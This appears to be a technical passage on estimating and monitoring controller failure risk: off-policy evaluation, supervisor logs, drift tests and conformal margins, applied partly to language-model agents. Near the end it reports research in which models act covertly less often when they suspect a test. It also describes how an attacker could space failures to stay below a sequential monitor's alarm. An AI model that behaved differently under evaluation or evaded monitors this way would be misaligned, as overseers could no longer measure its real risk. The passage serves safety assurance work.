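A bound on the probability that a run reaches an unlisted state does not improve on counting failures if the engineer only wants the probability that a run fails, since 300 safe runs would give the same 1% directly. The bound is more useful when a filter halts the controller in any unlisted state. If halting is safe, unlisted states then add nothing to the failure probability, and the bound is an upper limit on how often halts will interrupt the work.

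### Reweighting another controller's log

An engineer may have thousands of runs from an old controller and want to judge a new one before using it. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation. Let $\mu$ be the old controller's policy, also called the logging policy, and $\pi$ the new one's. The old controller produces a particular run with probability

$$p(x_0)\prod_{k=0}^{H-1}\mu(u_k\mid x_k)\,T(x_{k+1}\mid x_k,u_k)$$

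where $p(x_0)$ is the probability of the starting state. For the new controller, $\pi$ replaces $\mu$. Dividing one probability by the other cancels everything that belongs to the plant and leaves the importance weight

$$w=\prod_{k=0}^{H-1}\frac{\pi(u_k\mid x_k)}{\mu(u_k\mid x_k)}$$

The engineer adds up the weights of the failed runs and divides by the total number of runs. On average this gives the new controller's failure probability, because multiplying each run's old probability by $w$ gives its new one. The calculation needs no plant model, but it needs both controllers' input probabilities. A monitor that has only the new controller's records cannot compute $\pi$.

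The method also requires overlap: the old controller must have had some chance of applying every input that the new one might apply in the same state. Chen, Liu and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*, weaken this condition by exempting inputs that contribute nothing to the result. For a failure probability, this exempts inputs that can never lead to failure, but an engineer seldom knows in advance which inputs missing from the log are harmless.

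Suppose the old controller of the example plant always chose "go", then chose "hard" half the time in G and a tenth of the time in B. The new one always chooses "hard" in both. A run that fails at the first step has weight 1, a run with "hard" in G has weight 2, and a run with "hard" in B has weight 10. All other runs have weight 0. The estimate averages

$$0.05\times1+(0.45\times0.5\times0.05)\times2+(0.50\times0.1\times0.60)\times10=0.3725$$

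which is correct. It is also imprecise, and needs about 13 times as many runs as a direct test of the new controller.

If the old controller never chose "hard" in B, the last term vanishes and the estimate averages 0.0725, however long the log is. The average weight can help detect this problem. Over all runs, safe and failed, it should be 1, but here it is 0.50 because half of the new controller's runs have no counterpart in the log.

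Weights grow quickly with the horizon. If the ratio is 2 at each of 20 steps, the weight is $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576. This happens when the new controller always applies an input that the old one applied half the time. Only about one logged run in a million then matches the new controller at all 20 steps, and every other run has weight 0. A log of 10,000 runs would almost certainly give an estimated failure probability of zero, even for a controller that always fails.

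Language models make this worse because one response can contain hundreds of tokens, each a separate choice. *OTROPE* (2026) reports that the probabilities of long responses become vanishingly small and their ratios highly unstable. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) reduce the problem by using importance sampling from a copy of the model adjusted to make a specified rare event common. They tested the method on two small models and more than 300 events. For one family of events, with probabilities from one in ten million to one in a billion, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. But the method requires access to the model's weights and covers only the randomness in the model's output for a fixed prompt, so a monitor that has only a log cannot use it.

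### When the logging policy is unknown or deterministic

A deterministic controller, such as a language model at temperature 0, applies its chosen input with probability 1 and any other input with probability 0. If the new controller would have chosen differently even once during a run, that run has weight 0. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) gives an example with three items to rank, in which the logging policy never produces five of the six possible orders.

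When the logging policy is random but unknown, the engineer can estimate its probabilities from the log, but small errors in the low probabilities can change the weights a lot. If the policy chose "hard" in 2 of 100 visits to B, the true probability of "hard" could be from 0.2% to 7%. For a new controller that always chooses "hard", the weight could then be from 14 to about 400.

*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) assumes that the log comes from an unknown mixture of language models. Instead of using weights, it learns a model of the environment and runs the new agent inside it, so it doesn't need the old probabilities. However, the learned model still has to predict how the environment responds to inputs that the log may lack.

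An operator who expects to evaluate future controllers can make the current one choose at random and record the probability of each choice. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) proves that choosing uniformly gives the best worst-case accuracy when nothing is known about the future policy. It warns that this policy also selects undesirable actions. In the example plant, choosing uniformly in B would cause a failure in 35% of visits.

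Analysts often limit very large weights or drop the cases without overlap. *DOLCE* (2025) points out that these remedies usually change the population that the estimate describes. An estimate that leaves out B may be accurate for the remaining runs, but most of the risk lies in B.

A log can sometimes determine the difference in risk between two controllers even when it can't determine the risk of either one. Suppose the log covers both inputs in G and neither in B, and that the old and new controllers behave identically except that the new one is gentle in G. Replacing "hard" with "gentle" in G lowers the failure probability by 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.0225, whatever both controllers do in B. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) applies this reasoning to policies that choose tools and gives bounds for cases where the log does not determine the difference.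 An operator can use the difference to decide whether an update is an improvement, but not whether either version is safe enough.

### Estimators with smaller weights

Marginalised importance weighting avoids the long product by using a separate ratio for each step:

$$w_k(x,u)=\frac{\Pr_\pi(x_k=x,\;u_k=u)}{\Pr_\mu(x_k=x,\;u_k=u)}$$

Each recorded step can be weighted by the probability that the new controller would be in state $x$ and apply input $u$ at step $k$, divided by the same probability for the controller that produced the log. To estimate the new controller's failure probability, the engineer adds up the weights of the steps at which a run failed and divides by the number of runs. If earlier inputs soon stop affecting the plant, the ratio can stay near 2 even in a long run. However, computing the numerator requires an estimate of the plant, and the recorded state must include everything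 the next step depends on.

The version in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) gives later steps less weight. This discounting is common for rewards but unsuitable for a failure probability. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a failure at step 40 would count as only about two thirds of a failure.

A doubly robust estimator combines weights with predictions. Let $\hat Q_k(x,u)$ be the predicted failure probability after input $u$ in state $x$, and $\hat V_k(x)$ the average of these predictions over the new controller's inputs. For each run, the engineer computes

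$$\hat V_0(x_0)+\sum_{k}w_{0:k}\Big(\hat V_{k+1}(x_{k+1})-\hat Q_k(x_k,u_k)\Big)$$

and then averages over runs. Here $w_{0:k}$ is the product of the ratios up to step $k$, and $\hat V$ is 1 after a failure and 0 at a safe end. The sum corrects the predictions using what happened next. If the predictions are right, the corrections average zero. If they are wrong but the weights are right, the corrections remove the error on average.

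Neither safeguard works where overlap fails. In the example, if the old controller never chose "hard" in B, the estimate averages 0.0725 plus half the failure rate the engineer predicted for "hard" in B, and no logged run corrects that prediction. *Sparse Additive Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the field into importance weighting, learned plant models, learned value functions and doubly robust methods. All four need either data on the missing input or an assumption about it.

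Good coverage of individual states and inputs can be insufficient if part of the state is hidden and the logging policy depends on the past. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) proves this with an agent that moves along one of two identical-looking lanes. The agent can continue, or pass through a gate that puts it in a particular lane. The unknown is which lane it enters if it continues on its first move. The new controller always continues, so its result depends entirely on that lane.

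The old controller visits both lanes often and always chooses each input with a probability of at least one in six. But any gate erases the effect of the first move, so only runs without a gate are informative. The best possible method needs 43 logged runs to identify the right lane with 90% reliability when there are 4 steps, and 143,982 when there are 24. Seven runs of the new controller would be enough in either case. An engineer therefore cannot rule out this problem by checking how often each state and input occurs. Jajoo built this case to be difficult, though, so ordinary logs may be more informative.

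### Collecting the missing data

As Li and colleagues note, more runs under the same logging policy cannot fill a gap if that policy never visits the missing states and inputs. They propose extra runs, called probes, and choose the probe policy to minimise

$$\sum_{x,u}\frac{d(x,u)^2}{q(x,u)}$$

where $d$ is the share of steps that the new controller would spend on each state and input, and $q$ is the share in the old log and the probes together. The sum is 1 when the two match and becomes infinite if the data lack anything that the new controller uses. The error of the final estimate has an upper bound proportional to this sum divided by the number of runs.

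A probe has to reach the missing states through the plant's own dynamics. To reach B, for example, it has to choose "go" and wait until chance leads there. Li and colleagues include this limit in the optimisation and update the plan after each batch of probes, usually in three rounds. In a grid, a simulated lunar lander and a driving task based on real traffic logs, their method gave more accurate estimates than other ways of choosing the probes. The method requires the new controller's input probabilities, which the engineer would have to obtain by querying the controller if it is opaque.

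The risk of collecting data depends on which kind of coverage is missing. Suppose the engineer wants to know what a deterministic controller does in B. A supervisor can let the controller choose "go", record the input it proposes if the plant reaches B, and then apply the fallback's input instead. If the fallback also takes over in G, each run fails with probability 0.10. Reaching B takes two runs on average, so the expected number of failures is 0.2. It would be about 0.75 if the controller stayed in charge and chose "hard" everywhere. If the engineer can show the controller a description of B without running the plant, the test causes no failures, but its result is useful only if the controller would respond the same way during a real run.

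Learning how the plant responds to "hard" in B would cause many more failures. Estimating its 60% failure rate to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 92 trials, of which about 55 would fail. Only using a simulator or a harmless copy of the plant could avoid these failures.

Chen and colleagues limit the risk by requiring that the data-collecting policy's expected cost exceed that of the new controller being evaluated by at most a chosen percentage. They also prove that the resulting estimate varies less than one obtained by running the new controller directly. If the percentage is zero, collecting the data is no more dangerous on average than running the new controller, which could itself be very dangerous.

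In *SaVeR*, Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak (2024) instead compare the total cost with that of a trusted default policy, and return to the default whenever the allowance is used up. They show that in some systems no strategy can satisfy such a limit and still collect data efficiently, even if it knows the relevant properties of the system in advance. This can happen when collecting the missing information requires costly inputs.

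### Logs made under a supervisor

A supervisor blocks dangerous inputs before they reach the plant, so the log may contain those inputs but not the states they would have led to.

Suppose a controller chooses "go" and then "hard" in both G and B, and a supervisor replaces "hard" with "gentle" in B. The supervised system fails in 12.25% of runs, while the controller alone would fail in 37.25%. Counting failures in the supervised system's log, or fitting a predictor to it, gives 12.25%. That figure is correct if the supervisor stays in place, but an operator who removed the supervisor because so few runs had failed would triple the failure rate.

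The log has to record both the proposed input and the applied one. If it contains only the proposals, "hard" in B appears to fail 10% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. If it contains only the applied inputs, the controller appears to be gentle in B. Retries can also be misleading, because a language model that has just read a refusal may propose something it otherwise wouldn't.

With a complete log, the engineer can still estimate several things:

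- the failure probability of the supervised system, by counting runs
- the controller's first proposal in every visited state, including proposals that the supervisor refused
- the plant's response to accepted inputs, if the supervisor based its decisions only on recorded information

The log also gives a range for the controller's failure probability without the supervisor. Assuming that the supervisor's presence doesn't affect the controller, a supervised run is the same as an unsupervised one until the first refusal. This probability is therefore at least the share of runs that fail before any refusal, and at most that share plus the share of runs with a refusal. In the example, these limits are 0.0725 and 0.5725. A plant model can narrow the range by supplying the risk of each refused input. If refusals are frequent, as in the real quadrotor flight, nearly every run contains one and the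 range extends from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

Importance weights cannot recover the missing part, because an input that the supervisor always refuses has probability zero in the log. The supervisor could restore overlap by occasionally accepting such an input at random and recording the probability. If it accepted "hard" in B 2% of the time, the failure probability would rise by 0.50 × 0.02 × 0.50, or half a percentage point, and a thousand runs would include about ten trials of "hard" in B. The added risk may be acceptable for a cheap plant, but not if a failure could kill someone.

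### Hidden causes of both input and outcome

A log with many examples of every state and input can still be misleading if the controller acted on information that the log does not contain. Suppose an agent deletes a directory only after reading that a backup exists, but the log does not record this. After a thousand deletions without harm, deleting looks safe from the log. A new agent that deletes without checking will cause harm whenever there is no backup.

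Let $z$ be the hidden fact. The harm rate in the log is

$$\sum_z \Pr(z\mid x,u)\,\Pr(\text{harm}\mid x,u,z)$$

but the rate for a controller that always applies $u$ in state $x$ is

$$\sum_z \Pr(z\mid x)\,\Pr(\text{harm}\mid x,u,z)$$

The two expressions differ because the old controller's choice of $u$ depended on $z$, which statisticians call a confounder. This causes an error when an engineer applies the old log to a new controller, whether by reweighting the log or by estimating the plant's responses from it. A count of runs for the old controller is unaffected, because that controller will keep checking for backups.

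Confounding can also make a protective input look dangerous. Suppose a car brakes hard only when an obstacle appears, and still crashes in 20% of those cases. If the log does not record obstacles, hard braking appears to cause a crash 20% of the time, and gentle braking appears never to cause one. A supervisor built from this log would replace hard braking with gentle braking, causing crashes that hard braking would have avoided.

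More data of the same kind does not help. Baheri and Wei's test for missing facts would detect that the log omits whether a backup exists only if an earlier recorded state helped to predict whether one does. Without further assumptions, the log gives only a range for the effect of an input. The harm rate from always deleting is at least the share of visits in which the agent deleted and caused harm, and at most that share plus the share in which it did something else. If the agent deleted in half of its visits and never caused harm, the range is 0 to 50%. If, in addition, backups exist half the time and deleting without one is always harmful, the true harm rate is 50%.

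A hidden cause, such as something in an agent's prompt, can also last a whole run. Like the controller fault discussed earlier, it makes the steps within a run depend on one another. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) reports a related problem in selecting safe training data, where reweighting single steps breaks the connection between them, while choosing whole runs preserves it.

The most direct remedy is to record everything the controller could observe. For a language-model agent, this means storing the whole transcript, although the engineer still has to work out which parts matter. If recording everything is impossible, the engineer can choose some inputs at random so that they don't depend on the hidden fact. This carries the same risk as any other deliberate data collection.

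## When the controller or its surroundings change

A log with perfect coverage still describes only the controller, plant and starting conditions that produced it. Stationarity, the condition that none of these has changed since, can fail in four ways:

- The policy changes, because a developer updates the controller or because the controller keeps learning.
- The policy depends on time or on a memory that the monitor cannot see. An agent that keeps notes from earlier runs, for example, may act differently in its hundredth run than in its first.
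- The plant or its disturbances drift, as when brakes wear or a server starts to reject calls it used to accept.
- Runs start from different conditions.

| Method | Policy update | Time or hidden memory | Change in the plant | New starting conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting safe runs | Fails | Holds if nothing carries over between runs | Fails | Fails |
| Predictors learned from logged runs | Fails | Fails unless the predictor's inputs capture it | Fails | A fitted chain may hold, a conformal margin fails |
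| Bounds over every policy that fits the record | Fails if the bound uses recorded inputs | Fails if the bound uses recorded inputs | Fails | Holds after recalculation |
| Supervisor with a safe fallback | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds if the fallback is safe enough from the new start |
| Bound from logs for any controller | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds after recalculation |

A bound over all controllers still holds if the policy is updated or the controller has hidden memory, but it depends on the plant. If wear in the small example plant raises the risk of "hard" in B from 0.60 to 0.80, the worst-case failure probability rises from 0.3725 to 0.4725 and the old bound is too low. If runs start in B instead, the operator needs the bound for that state, which is 0.60 without wear. Baheri and Wei prove a confidence statement that covers every starting state at once, so the operator can change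 the starting state without collecting a new log.

### The cost of a policy change

A small update should have a small effect on safety, and an engineer can bound that effect without knowing the plant. The total variation distance between two policies in a state is

$$\tfrac12\sum_u\big|\pi(u\mid x)-\pi'(u\mid x)\big|$$

which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old policy $\pi$ and the new policy $\pi'$ give to any set of inputs. Suppose it is at most $a$ in every state.

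The argument extends the one for an imitated controller, in which two runs with the same start and disturbances can part only after their inputs differ. The two input distributions overlap by at least $1-a$, so we can draw the two inputs together in such a way that each has its correct distribution and they differ with probability at most $a$. The probability that they differ at least once in $H$ steps is then at most $1-(1-a)^H$, so

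$$\big|P_{\text{fail}}(\pi')-P_{\text{fail}}(\pi)\big|\le 1-(1-a)^H\le Ha$$

With $a=0.001$ and 50 steps, the failure probability changes by at most 0.05. With $a=0.01$ and 100 steps, the bound $Ha$ is 1, which rules nothing out, and the sharper expression gives 0.63, which is hardly more useful.

Some plants reach this limit. If the old controller never chose a fatal input and the new one chooses it with probability $a$ at every step, the failure probability rises from zero to $1-(1-a)^H$. In other plants, the failure probability rises by less than the limit. If an update makes the example controller choose "hard" instead of "gentle" in 1% of visits to B, the two-step bound is 0.02, but the failure probability rises by only 0.50 × 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.0025.

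A controller that changes by 0.001 after every run may have moved by 0.05 after 50 runs, which makes the bound for a 50-step horizon vacuous. If the policy has memory, $a$ must also hold for every history, which is hard to check by sampling. Even if the old controller always gives the same input after a certain history, we would have to see the new one give that input about 3,000 times in a row to conclude, with 95% confidence, that $a$ is at most 0.001 for that history.

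For a deterministic controller, the distance in a state is either 0 or 1, so a single changed input makes $a$ equal to 1. The engineer can then bound the probability that a run reaches a changed input by replaying the old log through the new controller. At each step, the engineer gives the controller the recorded history and checks whether it chooses the recorded input. As with an imitated copy, this bound also limits the difference between the two failure probabilities. The engineer must be able to query the new controller but does not have to run the plant again.

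The same argument covers the other changes. If the probabilities of the next state move by at most $b$ for every state and input, and those of the starting state by at most $c$, then the failure probability changes by at most

$$c+H(a+b)$$

A change in starting conditions counts once, whereas a change in the policy or the plant counts at every step.

### Testing for a change

When nobody announces a change, the operator has to detect it from new runs. A common mistake is to repeat an ordinary statistical test after every observation, because each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm. *Who Drifted* (2026) examines this in systems where one language model grades another's answers. A test with a nominal 5% error rate, applied to a moving window at every observation, raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged streams from one data set and 67% from another.

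A sequential test avoids this by limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Suppose an operator accepts a failure probability of 1% per run and wants to detect a rise to 5%. The operator keeps a score that starts at 1, multiplies it by 0.05/0.01 = 5 after each failure, and multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, after each safe run. As long as the failure probability stays at or below 1%, the score does not rise on average, which makes it a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20. An operator who raises an alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however long the test runs.

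*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) averages such scores over many possible failure rates, so the operator does not have to guess the new rate. Its proof requires only that each run's failure probability, given everything that happened before, is within the accepted limit, so the runs need not be independent.

The test takes time to detect a higher failure rate. If the rate in the example is 5% from the beginning, the alarm comes after roughly 90 runs on average, four or five of which fail. If the rate rises to 5% only after 1,000 runs at 1%, the score has typically fallen to about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, and making up this loss takes about 600 further runs. An attacker who knows the test could also keep the score below the alarm threshold by spacing failures evenly, causing 26 failures in 1,000 runs when the accepted rate allows about ten.

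*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) addresses the slow response to late changes. The method divides the initial score among many smaller scores, each of which starts to change at a different time. The one that starts just after the shift has lost nothing during the long unchanged period. Dividing the score adds a delay that grows only with the logarithm of the time before the shift. In the example, this delay would be about 170 extra runs plus a smaller term, instead of 600. Liu and colleagues also prove that no test with a permanent limit on false alarms can avoid a logarithmic delay.

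One method for detecting shifts monitors a number computed from each new observation, such as a classifier's uncertainty, and compares it with a fixed reference set. If a method instead compares each new value with all earlier ones, values from after the shift gradually join the comparison group and begin to look normal. The experiments used synthetic data and artificially corrupted images, not data from a control system. An earlier detector's median delay grew about ninefold when the shift came after 4,000 unshifted samples. When the shift came after 4,000 to 8,000 such samples, the fixed-reference method detected it two to five times faster than earlier methods.

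For a controller, the monitored number could be the error of a plant model or a safety predictor. These errors give information in every run, while an operator who relies on failures must wait for several before detecting a change. However, a changed input in a rarely visited state affects the errors only when a run reaches that state, so a long period without alarms does not prove that the policy is unchanged.

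An alarm can also mean that the test's assumptions were wrong from the start. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) applied sequential detectors to real streams of forecasts, and they raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold tried. The automatic response to those alarms caused the damage. The paper recommends running the deployed detector on data known to be clean and counting its alarms. An operator should also know how much harm the response would do if an alarm were false. *WATCH* (2025) aims to reduce unnecessary alarms with a test that adapts to mild shifts and helps to identify the cause of harmful ones.

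### Discarding old runs

If the system drifts slowly, the operator can count only the last $w$ runs. A short window gives a loose statistical bound, and a long one includes runs from conditions that no longer apply. Suppose the failure probability rises by at most $d$ from one run to the next and none of the last $w$ runs failed. The $3/n$ rule still bounds the average failure probability over the window if the runs are independent, and the next run's probability exceeds that average by at most about $dw/2$. The 95% bound for the next run is therefore

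$$\frac3w+\frac{dw}{2}$$

If the failure probability can rise by $d$ per run, the best window has $\sqrt{6/d}$ runs and gives a bound of $\sqrt{6d}$. For a rise of one in a million per run, that is about 2,450 runs and a bound of 0.25%. For a rise of one in 10,000, it is about 245 runs and a bound of 2.4%. More data would not lower either bound.

The rate $d$ has to come from knowledge of the system, such as how fast a part wears. A window also doesn't protect against a sudden change. On the day after a model update, for example, every run in the window comes from the old model.

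### Margins that allow for a bounded shift

Conformal prediction sets a margin from the errors on earlier runs, on the assumption that the new run comes from the same conditions. Robust conformal prediction relaxes this by letting the engineer specify a largest permitted shift $\varepsilon$. If the distribution of errors moves by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation, the probability that an error exceeds a given margin rises by at most $\varepsilon$. To fail in at most a share $\delta$ of new runs, the engineer therefore chooses a margin that fails in only $\delta-\varepsilon$ of runs under the old conditions. With $n$ calibration runs, this is the $k$-th smallest error, where

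$$k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\delta+\varepsilon)\rceil$$

With 99 runs, a 95% target and a shift of 0.03, the engineer takes the 98th smallest error instead of the 95th. Once the shift $\varepsilon$ reaches the allowed failure probability $\delta$, no finite margin is enough. A 99% guarantee is therefore possible only for shifts smaller than 0.01.

The bound for a policy change can serve as $\varepsilon$, because the errors cannot shift more than the runs do. An update with $a=0.001$ over 50 steps gives $\varepsilon=0.05$. The engineer can then get a 90% guarantee by calibrating at 95%, but cannot get a 95% guarantee at any calibration level.

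*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the method on a simulated swarm of five drones. At step 50 of a flight, the monitor predicts whether one drone will avoid the ground and the obstacles and reach its goal by step 120. The reference speed was 6 in the calibration flights and 5.9 in the test flights. The researchers estimated the shift as 0.172 and aimed for a success rate of 80%. With 500 calibration flights, the robust rule selects the 487th smallest error, while the ordinary rule selects the 401st. Over 50 repetitions, the robust margin's success rates centred above 80%. The ordinary margin fell short of the target in a second test, with an added communication requirement and an estimated shift of 0.140.

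A speed difference of less than 2% used up most of the permitted 20%. The experiment also needed 500 flights at the new speed to estimate $\varepsilon$, and an operator with that many flights could calibrate on them directly. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee fails. The method is most useful when an engineer can limit the shift by other means.

The guarantee depends on how the errors shift, whatever the cause. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that a robot may make the same errors when it starts further from obstacles than before, in which case its guarantee still holds.

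A planned update is a special case, since the developer knows both policies. It can still change the surroundings, because a pedestrian may react differently to a faster car. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, assume a limit $\beta$ on how far the pedestrian's path can move per unit change in the car's planned inputs. After each update, they set the margin for the pedestrian's position to

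$$r_{\text{new}}=q+\beta\,\|\pi_{\text{new}}-\pi_{\text{old}}\|$$

where $q$ is the margin measured under the old policy and the last factor is the largest change in any input. The new plan depends on the margin, and the margin depends on the new plan, so the planner has to find a pair that fits together. It can search for one, or use a formula that assumes that the plan changes by a limited amount when the margin does.

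In a simulation with a car and a pedestrian, the researchers aimed to keep the pedestrian within the margin in 90% of runs. They ran each policy 1,000 times before the next update. With the allowance for the policy change, coverage stayed at the target and the margin settled near 0.78. When they measured a new margin after each update but left out the allowance, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early updates and recovered only once the policy changed little between updates. Coverage also collapsed when they kept the initial margin throughout.

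Their second simulation, with one quadcopter among five others, was an easier test. The margin fell from 8 metres to 3.82 after one update and to about 1 after five. No method caused a collision, even without the allowance, because the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions and hardly reacted to the updates. The approach needs a reliable value for $\beta$ and a measure of how far apart two inputs are, which tool calls generally lack.

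### Margins that adapt to errors

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, requires no limit on the shift. It widens the margin after an error and narrows it after a success. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) applies it to safety filters, with the update rule

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-e_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target error rate, $\lambda$ is a step size, and $e_t$ is 1 if the outcome of forecast $t$ fell outside its margin and 0 otherwise. The next margin aims to cover a share $1-\alpha_{t+1}$ of outcomes. Adding up the first $T$ updates gives

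$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t=\alpha+\frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\lambda T}$$

When $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the margin becomes unlimited and no error can occur, so $\alpha_t$ cannot fall much further. Similarly, it cannot rise far above 1. The last term therefore shrinks towards zero as the number of forecasts grows, whatever the sequence of outcomes. If $\alpha$, $\alpha_1$ and $\lambda$ are all 0.05, the error rate over 1,000 forecasts is at most 5.2%.

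This describes the average over a long series and gives no probability for the next run. As with the open window in the heated room, the margin can meet its target overall and still fail whenever certain conditions occur. An irreversible failure may also end the series long before the average becomes meaningful.

The margins can also become useless. With the same settings, two errors in a row push $\alpha_t$ to −0.045. The margin is then unlimited for at least 18 forecasts, and a filter that relies on it would have to treat every input as unsafe. Smaller steps avoid such jumps but make the method respond more slowly. According to *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026), shrinking the steps at a suitable rate keeps the long-run guarantee and lets the margin settle on the correct value if conditions do not change. But the method then reacts slowly to late changes.

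The rule also needs the outcome of each forecast. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) covers a drifting plant whose model adapts during the run, where the controller cannot observe the model's error directly. The method combines errors over several steps, and its safety result is again long-run and asymptotic. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) compares robust and adaptive margins for predicting collisions up to five steps ahead. It describes the robust guarantee as slightly stronger, but only the adaptive guarantee holds under a shift of any size.

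### Language-model controllers

Language-model agents are especially likely to violate stationarity. Baheri and Wei expect operators to replace the model every few months, and an operator who uses a hosted model may not know when the provider has changed it. Even if the model stays the same, a new system prompt or a new file in the agent's memory changes the policy and alters every later transcript. A bound on $a$ would have to hold for all of these transcripts.

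A certificate that covers any controller still holds when the model is replaced, but an update often changes more than the model. Baheri and Wei's certificate requires that the environment, interface, permissions, list of facts and definition of harm all stay the same. If the new model comes with an extra tool, the operator needs data on that tool before permitting its use anywhere it could lead to harm. Wan and colleagues require the supervisor to fix the permitted inputs before it sees the controller's proposal. This rule also covers any other text from the controller, so an agent's assurance that a backup exists must not by itself be enough to permit a deletion.

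The failure probability depends on the surroundings as well as the model. For example, attacks on Baheri and Wei's largest unfiltered model succeeded 79.5% of the time, which implies a failure probability of about 0.8% if one episode in a hundred contains such an attack and about 40% if half do. The engineer can adjust for the frequency of attacks only because the log records which episodes contained one. The adjusted estimate would be too low if a new kind of attack succeeded more often.

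A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, so a log of tests may misrepresent its behaviour in real use. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported evidence of this in September 2025, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, and these actions became much rarer in their tests. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in an evaluation, and the researchers found that this awareness itself made covert actions less frequent. They could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

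The effect on an estimate can be large. Suppose a model fails in 5% of the runs it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 90% of tests correctly and misclassifies 10% of real runs as tests, it fails in 0.5% of tests and 4.5% of real runs. A log of 1,000 tests would contain about five failures and give a 95% upper bound of about 1.1%, a quarter of the failure rate in real runs. More tests of the same kind would bring the bound closer to 0.5%, and a statistical check for change would detect none if it used only test runs.

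More realistic tests reduce the difference between testing and service, but an engineer cannot easily show that none remains. A filter that relies on the plant's responses works the same way whether or not the model recognises a test, although a test sandbox may respond differently from the real system. The operator can therefore run the model in service behind such a filter and count failures under real conditions.
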